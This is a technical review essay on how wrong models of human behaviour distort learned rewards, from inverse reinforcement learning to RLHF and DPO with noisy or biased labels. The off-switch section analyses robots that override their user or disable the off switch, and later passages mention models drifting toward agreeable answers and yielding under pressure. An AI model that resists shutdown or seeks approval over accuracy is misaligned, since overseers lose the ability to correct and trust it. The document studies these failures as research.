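Hong and colleagues also tested a bias that nobody had designed. They recorded 10 people playing the game and trained one policy to imitate them all, which they used as the demonstrator. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach a pad away from the centre. The researchers started with a learner that expected near-optimal flying and gradually mixed the imitation policy into its model of the demonstrator. As the model became more accurate, the error in the learner's estimate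 of the pad's position shrank, with no sign that a small mismatch could cause a large error.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. At the final step, the learner had a perfect model of its demonstrator, which nobody has of a real person. The earlier steps all lay directly between a wrong model and the right one, whereas a designer trying to improve a model may fix one mistake and introduce another. The learner also had only one number to infer in each test, so it could not attribute a mistake to the wrong feature, as a robot does when it learns from a clumsy push to tilt a cup.

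### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

The learner in these tests had the correct set of actions available to the person. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that set is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

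The same mistake can occur with a robot arm. Suppose a user wants the cup as low as possible, but from where she sits she can only push it to a height of 30 or 40 centimetres. She chooses 30. The learner has two hypotheses, that each extra 10 centimetres lowers her reward by one unit or that it raises her reward by one unit. It gives them equal prior probability and assumes β = 1.

| Heights the learner thinks she could have chosen | Odds that she prefers the cup low |
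|---|---|
| 30 and 40 (correct) | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 1 to 2.7 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 1 to 7.4 |

In the last row, her choice is the worst available for someone who likes the cup low, so the learner treats it as strong evidence of the opposite preference. Adding the 40-centimetre option gives the learner evidence that she avoided something worse, which weakens the false conclusion but does not reverse it.

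Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by whether the person really had the best option and by how the learner's choice set differs from hers. They leave out cases in which she does something outside the learner's choice set, because the learner can then detect the problem and fall back on safe behaviour. For each of the five remaining classes, they ran 24 simulations in gridworlds with lava and a goal. They measured regret as the reward the learner loses by having the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the wrong one happened to help.

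| Did the person have the best option? | The learner's choice set | Average regret | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 | Too confident |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 | Too cautious |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 | Too confident |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.228 | Too cautious |
| No | Does both | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

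The first two averages are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set with the learner's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided she would choose the same option from either set. The average regret is therefore zero if both versions are equally likely. But designers don't choose sets at random. If they regularly assume users are aware of options that users fail to notice, there is no reason to expect the losses and gains to cancel.

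The last class matches the bottom row of the cup example and is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst in the learner's set. In one simulation, the person had only two bad paths and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The learner wrongly assumed that she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys. Such reversals were rare but led to high regret. The median regret was zero in every class, and the high average in the last class came from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

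A single missing option can cause harm. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a large choice set, because this makes the worst class less likely. The cup example supports this advice, but the larger set there still gave the wrong answer.

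### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A learner can also be wrong about why the person acts. Someone who knows a robot is watching may exaggerate to make her point, for example by pushing the cup lower than she wants it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares "literal" people, who simply pursue their objective, with "pedagogic" people, who choose actions that teach it.

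In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person chooses either route half the time, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes she is literal, and at one if it assumes she is teaching. A robot that expects teaching from a literal person may therefore become certain of something false, while one that takes a teacher literally learns less than it could.

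Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch cannot do better than the first on any task. They assume that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

- A literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person, because teaching helps.
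- A literal robot with a literal person does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal person, because the literal robot is the best response to her.
- The mismatch with the literal robot is therefore at least as good as the one with the robot that expects teaching.

They tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants crossed a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or cost points. In one condition, they were rewarded only for their own score. In the other, they also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after seeing their demonstration. The robot had to infer which of eight reward functions was correct. As predicted, it did worse when it assumed that literal participants were teaching than when it assumed that teachers were acting literally.

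Surprisingly, taking people literally also worked slightly, though not significantly, better when they were trying to teach. The teaching model did better on simulated teachers, so the problem was that it didn't describe real ones well enough. The literal model fitted 30% of the real teachers better. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the robot using the teaching model fell only to 90% accuracy and still did better than the literal robot. People must have departed from the teaching model in other ways that the researchers didn't identify.

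The teaching model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal model did, even though it was no better for inferring their objective. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen using an example with two possible aims and three actions. The first action occurs only with the first aim, the third only with the second aim, and the second with both. A model can greatly underestimate how often people take the third action without misleading the learner, because that action identifies the aim anyway. Inference depends instead on how likely the model makes the second action under one aim relative to the other. In their example, one model gave the observed actions four times the probability that the other did, but gave the true aims a lower probability, 1/8 compared with 4/27.

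The bound that Hong and colleagues prove shows only that a smaller divergence lowers the largest possible error in the learned reward. The actual error can still rise as the divergence shrinks, as long as it stays below that limit. The bound therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a better model of the person will steadily improve the learned reward.

### Errors that leave the ranking intact

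A robot doesn't need the exact weights to behave well. It may be enough for the learned reward to rank policies in the same order as the true one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors preserve this ranking, and which preserve at least the best policies. They assume unlimited data, so only the wrong model can cause a mistake. The answers below are for a learner that uses the noisy-optimal model.

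| What the learner gets wrong | Are the best policies preserved? | Is the whole ranking preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| Other details of her choices, if she still takes the best action most often in every situation | Yes | No guarantee |
| How much she discounts later rewards | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The probabilities with which her actions lead to outcomes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

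A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this result. The result doesn't apply to Ghosal and colleagues' learners, which had little feedback and used weights of a fixed overall size.

To see the difference between the two columns, suppose a user prefers a low cup to a high one by 1 unit and a level cup to a tilted one by 2 units. Because of her habits, she picks the low cup 90% of the time and the level one 80% of the time. At β = 1, the learner infers preferences of about 2.2 and 1.4 units. It gets both favourites right, so a robot that can keep the cup low and level will do so. But if an obstacle forces the robot to give up one of them, it will keep the cup low and tilt it, although the user would rather have it high and level.

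The noisy-optimal model is still more robust than the assumption that people choose perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee under any kind of mismatch between that assumption and how people actually choose.

The result on discounting is more troubling, because designers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a person gains 900 points for picking up a parcel but loses 1,000 when she has to put it down one step later. With a discount of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900, so she doesn't care whether she handles the parcel. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.91 counts the loss as 910, and could fit her indifference by assigning the pickup 910 points. A robot that uses this reward with the correct discount of 0.9 would calculate a gain of 10 points each time it picks up the parcel and puts it down, so it might do this repeatedly.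 With larger rewards, a smaller error in the discount would have the same effect.

Errors about the probabilities of outcomes cause a similar problem. A person's behaviour depends only on an action's average reward across its possible outcomes, so a learner with slightly wrong probabilities can attribute the reward to the wrong outcome. Skalse and Abate also show that even a perfect model of the person does not guarantee the right policies once the learner moves to a setting where actions have different effects.

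The 2022 paper could only classify two rewards as equivalent or not, so it left open whether a tiny error in the discount does more than slight damage. To answer this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for opposite rankings. The distance ignores differences that don't affect the ranking, including overall size. They proved that if the discount or the outcome probabilities are wrong by any amount, the distance between the learned and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and that if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from a noisy-optimal model, it can't be guaranteed to be below 1.

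### Why the theorems disagree

The last result and Hong and colleagues' bound can both be true of the same person, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a user prefers the cup low by only 0.004 units. At β = 1, she should choose the low movement 50.1% of the time, but a slight habit reduces this to 49.9%. The learner then infers that she prefers the cup high by 0.004 units. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the ranking is reversed.

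| Mistake | Squared error in the weights | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A slight habit turns a preference of 0.004 into −0.004 | 0.000064 | 1 |
| A β half the true value turns weights of (3, 4) into (6, 8) | 25 | 0 |

The second row shows the opposite disagreement. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared error for these reasons, but their measure doesn't account for how much the person cares. The user in the first row loses only 0.004 units when the robot carries her cup high, and she would probably not notice. A reversed ranking is worrying when the stakes are high, and people usually choose more consistently when their preferences are strong.

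The two papers also differ in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate's proofs about discounting and outcomes allow any reward for any step, including the odd combination of gains and losses for the parcel. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the learner only had to infer one number, and their theorem assumes that a single θ fits the data best. A robot that scores movements by height, tilt and path length cannot represent the parcel reward, so that example doesn't apply to it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which the list of features that left out the user's laptop could not represent.

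Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward, so a single bad example rules out a guarantee. Their theorems don't show how often such examples occur. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest they are uncommon in simple tasks with natural biases, but can't show that they are absent from harder tasks.

The reversals that Freedman and colleagues found are consistent with both papers because the mismatch there is large. In the cup example, the user sometimes pushes the arm to 40 centimetres. If a learner assigns this zero probability, the divergence is infinite, and Hong and colleagues' bound places no limit on the error. Even a learner that includes all four heights has a divergence of about 2.1, over 150 times the divergence for the user who chose the low movement 80% of the time instead of 73%. An assumption that looks minor to the designer, such as which heights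 a seated person can reach, may therefore produce a large divergence.

### Whether the robot accepts correction

A wrong model can also affect whether a robot lets the person correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that doesn't know how much an action is worth to its user. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the user decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. They prove that if the user always decides correctly, a robot with the same objective as the user never does worse by waiting. If the user might make mistakes, waiting is worthwhile only when the robot is unsure enough about the action and the user is reliable enough.

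Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −2 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 on average. If the robot waits, a noisy-optimal user allows a good action, or stops a bad one, with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). Waiting is then worth 1.4 × p − 0.6 × (1 − p) = 2p − 0.6 on average.

| User's β | Chance that she decides correctly | Average value of waiting | Better choice for the robot |
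|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | Act immediately |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.50 | Act immediately |
| 0.42 | 70% | 0.80 | Either |
| 1 | 88% | 1.16 | Wait |
| Infinity | 100% | 1.40 | Wait |

The robot's own best guess is right 70% of the time, so it should wait if the user is right more often than that. If her β is 1 but the robot estimates it at 0.1, the robot overrides her. It loses 0.36 units on average and carries out harmful actions, which she would have stopped 88% of the time. If her β is 0.1 but the robot estimates it at 1, it waits for a user who decides almost at random and loses 0.30 units.

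The losses are similar, but only the first mistake takes the decision away from a competent user. But waiting is not always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

Overconfidence about the objective has the same effect as underrating the user. If a wrong model has led the robot to put the chance of a good action at 95% instead of 70%, it values acting immediately at 1.80 and waiting at 1.66. It will then override the user with β = 1, even though its estimate of her reliability is exactly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. They also warn against making the robot as unsure as possible, because that would make it useless. In their simulations, this extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more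 actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations for imperfect users assume a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and the noisy-optimal model for the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's decision depends on only five statistics, whatever the shape of its beliefs or the user's errors. Its analysis can therefore cover a user who mistakenly thinks an action is dangerous and usually blocks it. Both analyses cover a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn what the user wants might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

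A wrong β causes this problem only if the robot knows the size of the rewards independently. If it had learned the rewards from the user's earlier choices while assuming a β of 0.1 instead of 1, it would have overestimated them tenfold, at +20 and −20. The two errors would cancel because the product of β and the reward would still be 2, so the robot would correctly expect her to be right 88% of the time and would wait. But the errors don't cancel if the designer has fixed the overall size of the weights, as in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations and in the robot that infers β to detect missing features.

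This complicates Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess low when β is unknown. The low β that makes a robot cautious when it learns from feedback also makes it treat the user as less reliable when it decides whether to wait for her. A designer who sets β low for learning would therefore need to estimate the user's reliability separately before letting the robot decide whether the user may stop it.

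## Whether large preference datasets average the mistakes away

The robots in these experiments learned from a few pushes, demonstrations or comparisons, but developers train language models on many thousands of human judgements. For each one, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response that seems better. Random mistakes should cancel out over so many labels, so a large dataset might make the choice of error model unimportant, depending on what kind of mistakes the annotators make.

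### The reward model and its loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Training the reward model means minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

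σ of the difference is the probability that the noisy-optimal model gives to the annotator's choice at β = 1. The standard loss therefore fixes β at the same value for every annotator and every comparison. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and calls the choice model a local approximation to a more complex process.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It divides the language model's current probability of giving a response by its probability at the start of DPO, treats the logarithm of that ratio as the response's reward, and applies the same loss. Papers on DPO also use β, but for the strength of the penalty.

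### What more labels can repair

Suppose one response is better than another by 2 units, so that annotators should choose it 88% of the time. If random slips reverse a fifth of the labels, its share falls to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.73. With a flip rate of ε,

observed share = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true share.

If ε is below one half, a response that should win most of its comparisons still does. But when ε is 0.2, the reward model infers a gap of about 1 unit instead of 2. Gaps of 1 and 4 units shrink to about 0.6 and 1.3. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so no single change to β restores them all. A learner that is given ε can recover the original win rate exactly. In this example, it computes (0.73 − 0.2) / 0.6, which is 0.88.

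Random flips also preserve the order when there are many responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because each response's predicted wins match its actual wins at the minimum of the loss, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. Random flips apply the same increasing linear function to every win rate, so the ranking doesn't change.

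In experiments, reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the average score on a benchmark for reward models fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of the training labels were arbitrary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6% differed from those of a perfect judge. The trend seen with perfect labels persisted, although the paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

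Wu (2026) is less reassured in *Aligning to Illusions*. He reversed randomly chosen labels in a public dataset of conversations and trained two reward models on it. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the shrinking gap. However, the formula predicts this pattern. With 16% of labels reversed, a gap of 2 units shrinks to about 1.1, but the responses stay in the same order.

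The harm also depended on which labels were wrong, so the overall flip rate is not enough to predict it. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built the correction for a known flip rate into the loss. Write L for the ordinary loss on a label and L′ for the loss on the reversed label. Their loss is

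[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss removes the effect of flipped labels on average. Let L be the loss for the correct label, L′ the loss for the reversed label, and ε the probability of a flip. Before the division, a correct label contributes (1 − ε)L − εL′, with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped label contributes (1 − ε)L′ − εL, with probability ε. When these contributions are weighted by their probabilities and added, the L′ terms cancel and (1 − 2ε)L remains, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L.

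Chowdhury and colleagues show that, with the correction, the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons at a flip rate of ε as it would with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. They tested the corrected loss on a small language model that learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. With 40% of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 after 1,000 steps, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

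In practice, the developer doesn't know the flip rate. If labelers choose one response over another 73% of the time, the gap between the two could be 2 units with a fifth of the labels reversed, or 1 unit with none reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate, ε, by cross-validation, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods that estimate such error rates can be brittle in reward modelling.

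Guarding against noise can also make results worse when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with language models that learned to write reward functions for prioritising health workers. With clean labels, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and the paper's robust method had 35.3%. With some noise, ordinary DPO had 45.0% and the robust method had 63.9%. When noise is present, a global correction doesn't solve the problem either. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that performance with the loss function from Chowdhury and colleagues still fell noticeably as the flip rate rose to 30%.

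Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives a probability p that the chosen response is better, the method gives the label a probability of w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p). A weight of 1 counts the label fully, a weight of one half ignores it, and a weight of 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, so only labels that conflict with the model's predictions lose influence.

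Luo and colleagues tested this method, RW-DPO, against earlier ones using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and 19,852 comparisons. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels, so 50 means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, given the true flip rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
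| PLC-DPO, another 2026 method | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

These results are good, but only part of the improvement comes from finding the reversed labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO mixes each label with its reversal, and its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO slightly when no labels had been reversed. They may be correcting errors in the original labels, or they may keep the model from fitting any label too closely. A reward model judged the responses, so the win rates don't show which ones people would have preferred.

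No method can identify wrong labels perfectly, even if it already knows the true reward. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is equally likely to be reversed or not, the chance of misjudging it is at least 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference in true reward between the two options. This minimum is 27% for a gap of 1 unit and 12% for a gap of 2. Labels on other comparisons cannot reduce this error, but asking several people about the same comparison could.

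Robust losses help least with systematic errors, which matter most. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues made label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. RW-DPO reduced the error in the direction of the learned weights only from 0.59 to 0.57, compared with 0.15 for a learner with correct labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method outperformed other robust methods even when the flips depended on response length. A method can correct for a bias like this as long as the remaining labels contradict the biased ones, but none will if every judge shares the bias.

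### When every judge makes the same mistake

Suppose a short answer is 1 unit better than a padded one, but the padded one is 300 words longer and every judge unconsciously adds half a unit for each extra hundred words. The padded answer then seems 0.5 units better, and judges choose it 62% of the time. A reward model trained on a hundred of these labels may not detect the difference reliably, but one trained on a hundred thousand will almost certainly learn to score the padded answer higher.

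The reason is that maximum likelihood settles on the closest model available, whether or not that model is right. Let p be the share of judges who choose one response over another, and q the share that the reward model predicts. As labels accumulate, the average log-likelihood of this comparison approaches

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) turns this into

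[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)] − [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The first bracket depends only on the judges, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that Hong and colleagues used. Maximising the likelihood therefore means minimising the average divergence over the comparisons in the dataset. More labels bring the estimate closer to that minimum without moving the minimum closer to the truth.

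If every judge adds the same length bonus, a reward equal to the true reward plus that bonus predicts all their choices perfectly. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a reward learned by DPO can represent any bias that all annotators share. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same judges would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same bonus.

If the reward model cannot represent what the judges respond to, the closest model is wrong in a different way. Suppose the reward model counts worked examples but can't measure length, while the judges care about length but not about examples. In every comparison, one response has one more example than the other. In half of the comparisons, that response is also longer, and judges choose it 88% of the time. In the other half, the lengths are equal, and judges choose it 50% of the time. Because the model can't distinguish the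 two halves, it has to predict the same share for both. Its best prediction is the average, 69%, so it learns that an example is worth about 0.8 units. The average divergence between its predictions and the judges' choice rates stays at about 0.09 no matter how many labels are collected.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) used a simulation to compare data that followed the noisy-optimal model with data that did not. Both kinds of data were constructed to have the same best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons grew, the learned reward approached that reward in both cases, but the error in the predicted choices remained larger for the data that did not follow the model.

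The closest model also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If only a tenth of the comparisons had paired the extra example with extra length, the learned value of an example would have been about 0.15 units. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) analyse systems whose own behaviour determines their data. They consider a language model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy. The feedback on its agreeable answers can fit this mistaken view and lead it to give more of them, so the mistake can sustain itself.

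The second stage of RLHF can then magnify a modest bias. A model fully optimized in that stage gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the short and padded answers start out equally likely and the padded one scores 0.5 higher, its share rises to 62% at λ = 1 and to 99.3% at λ = 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which this process makes acceptable responses less common, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability in training.

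Annotators may share biases other than a preference for longer responses. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they may also reward confidence when the answer is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the judgments of people who work under the same conditions can shift in the same direction on the same kinds of prompts, and that a reward model will probably learn the shift. Some bias may not come from the annotators at all. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed at random, so that they carried no information.

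### Judges who want different things

Annotators can also give contradictory labels without making any mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". It includes who the annotator is and what instructions she was following.

They describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at +10. The information is worth +1.2 on average, but only 20% of users prefer to see it. The reward model therefore learns a value of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

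More comparisons would not help. If the poorer students valued the information at only +2, its average value would be −0.4, but everyone would make the same choices as before. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases from comparisons alone, because comparisons show which response each person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even with unlimited data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for annotators who each follow the noisy-optimal model. The pooled reward ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but here the grant affects some students far more than others.

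The average isn't always the right target, because a few people with extreme preferences influence it heavily. Win rates have problems too, since an annotator who understands how the reward model pools votes may have a reason to misreport her preferences.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each response a range of scores instead of one score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden affects the labels. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the annotators had used. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one, on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

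| Training labels and method | Preferred the harmful response | Chose the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score for each response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using the low end of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the last model used the average of the range instead of its low end, it scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from scoring cautiously where the labels conflicted. The method detects disagreement between judges but not a bias they all share, because a shared bias would not widen the range.

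### Judges of unequal skill

Standard RLHF also gives every annotator the same β. Suppose a learner knows that one of two responses is better by 1 unit, but not which one. A label from a careful judge with β = 3 should multiply the odds in favor of the chosen response by 20, while one from a careless judge with β = 0.3 should multiply them by only 1.35. A learner that assumes β = 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 for either label, so two careless judges can outvote one careful judge.

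Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β vary with the question as well as the person, since someone may judge one part of a task well and another poorly. They simulated four teachers, each with a high β for a different kind of movement, who compared the movements of simulated robots. For each comparison, the learner chose either a random teacher or the one with the highest β.

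| How the learner chose teachers | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the comparison | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The numbers are average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations. The gain is clear for walking but less certain for the pole, where results varied widely. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also found that choosing the best teacher wasn't always enough, because some pairs of movements were too different for any teacher to compare well. Choosing pairs that were both similar and informative raised the averages to 794 and 939.

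The learner in these simulations knew every teacher's β, which no one knows for real annotators. Later methods try to estimate annotators' skill from their labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) identified groups of attentive and casual users in simulated comparisons, which would let a developer filter out the casual ones. *REALM* (2026) learns one skill value for each annotator without seeing correct answers. On four datasets with several possible answers, it estimated the most reliable annotator's skill at between 0.81 and 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On a dataset with two possible answers, the estimate was 0.28. This is discouraging for preference data, since a comparison also has only two possible answers.

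Without correct answers to check against, methods that estimate annotators' skill have to rely on how well each person's labels agree with everyone else's. If most annotators favour long responses, the few who don't will look unskilled, and a developer who filters them out will strengthen the bias towards length.

### Discounting comparisons that look biased

As described earlier, Horter and colleagues lower β when a second language model, the judge, suspects a cognitive bias in the chosen response. If D is the judge's estimate of that probability, they set

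β = σ(k × (t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and t was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

Letting β vary succeeded where every fixed β failed because a trusted label can then outweigh several distrusted ones. If three of four annotators choose the biased answer, a reward model with a fixed β learns that this answer is better by (ln 3)/β. A lower β makes the preference larger, and no positive value reverses it. But if the three biased choices have a β of 0.05 and the correct one has 0.95, the loss is smallest when the correct answer scores about 2.6 units higher. The second stage of training then magnifies whichever preference the reward model has learned, which is how labels that were right a quarter of the time could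 produce a language model that was right less than 2% of the time.

Horter and colleagues varied how many simulated labels were biased. Their main dataset contained about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
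|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also raised a second language model's score from 45.8% before training to 60.0%, and did not significantly change its performance on an unrelated test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset, a model trained with adjusted β reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for models trained with fixed β, although the test had only 21 questions.

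The method assumes that bias is visible in the chosen response. When Horter and colleagues lowered β according to the question alone, accuracy on the small dataset was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when they used only the response. If every label on a question gets the same β, the majority's choice still prevails. Basing β on the response also preserves valuable evidence from annotators who avoid a common mistake.

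For the large dataset, Horter and colleagues used 20 human-labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores for those types. The judge then identified the more biased response in 82.2% of pairs. To apply the same correction, a developer would need to know which bias might affect each comparison, and ordinary preference data does not include this information. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and found that the adjusted values of β still helped more than they harmed. However, they based this finding on a calculation on the weights and did not retrain the language model with the noisier judge.

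Every question in these tests had a correct answer. But when two people prefer different styles of writing, there may be no error to correct, and a judge that mistakes an unusual taste for a bias will discount what that person actually wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and justify their approach by limiting it to biases that psychologists have documented for decades.

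### Replacing the judges with models

Developers can also have a language model supply the labels. This removes some human errors, such as those caused by fatigue, but a model trained on human writing may have learned people's biases. The language model that Horter and colleagues started with chose the correct answer less than half the time, so its labels would have been worse than random ones. The judge, a related model from the same developer, did much better when asked which response was more biased. Asking a model to look for a specific error may therefore work better than asking which response it prefers, at least when people have checked how well it recognises that error.

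Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to check them, though it does not mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong.

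Wu then falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But some models relied on reading their earlier explanations to notice the error. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given its choice without an explanation. Most models also gave up their choices when the experimenter pressed them to change their minds, with a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 models for which the comparison was valid. A developer who collects labels with a single neutral question would avoid this pressure, so the results are more relevant to systems in which a judge discusses its verdict with a user or another model.

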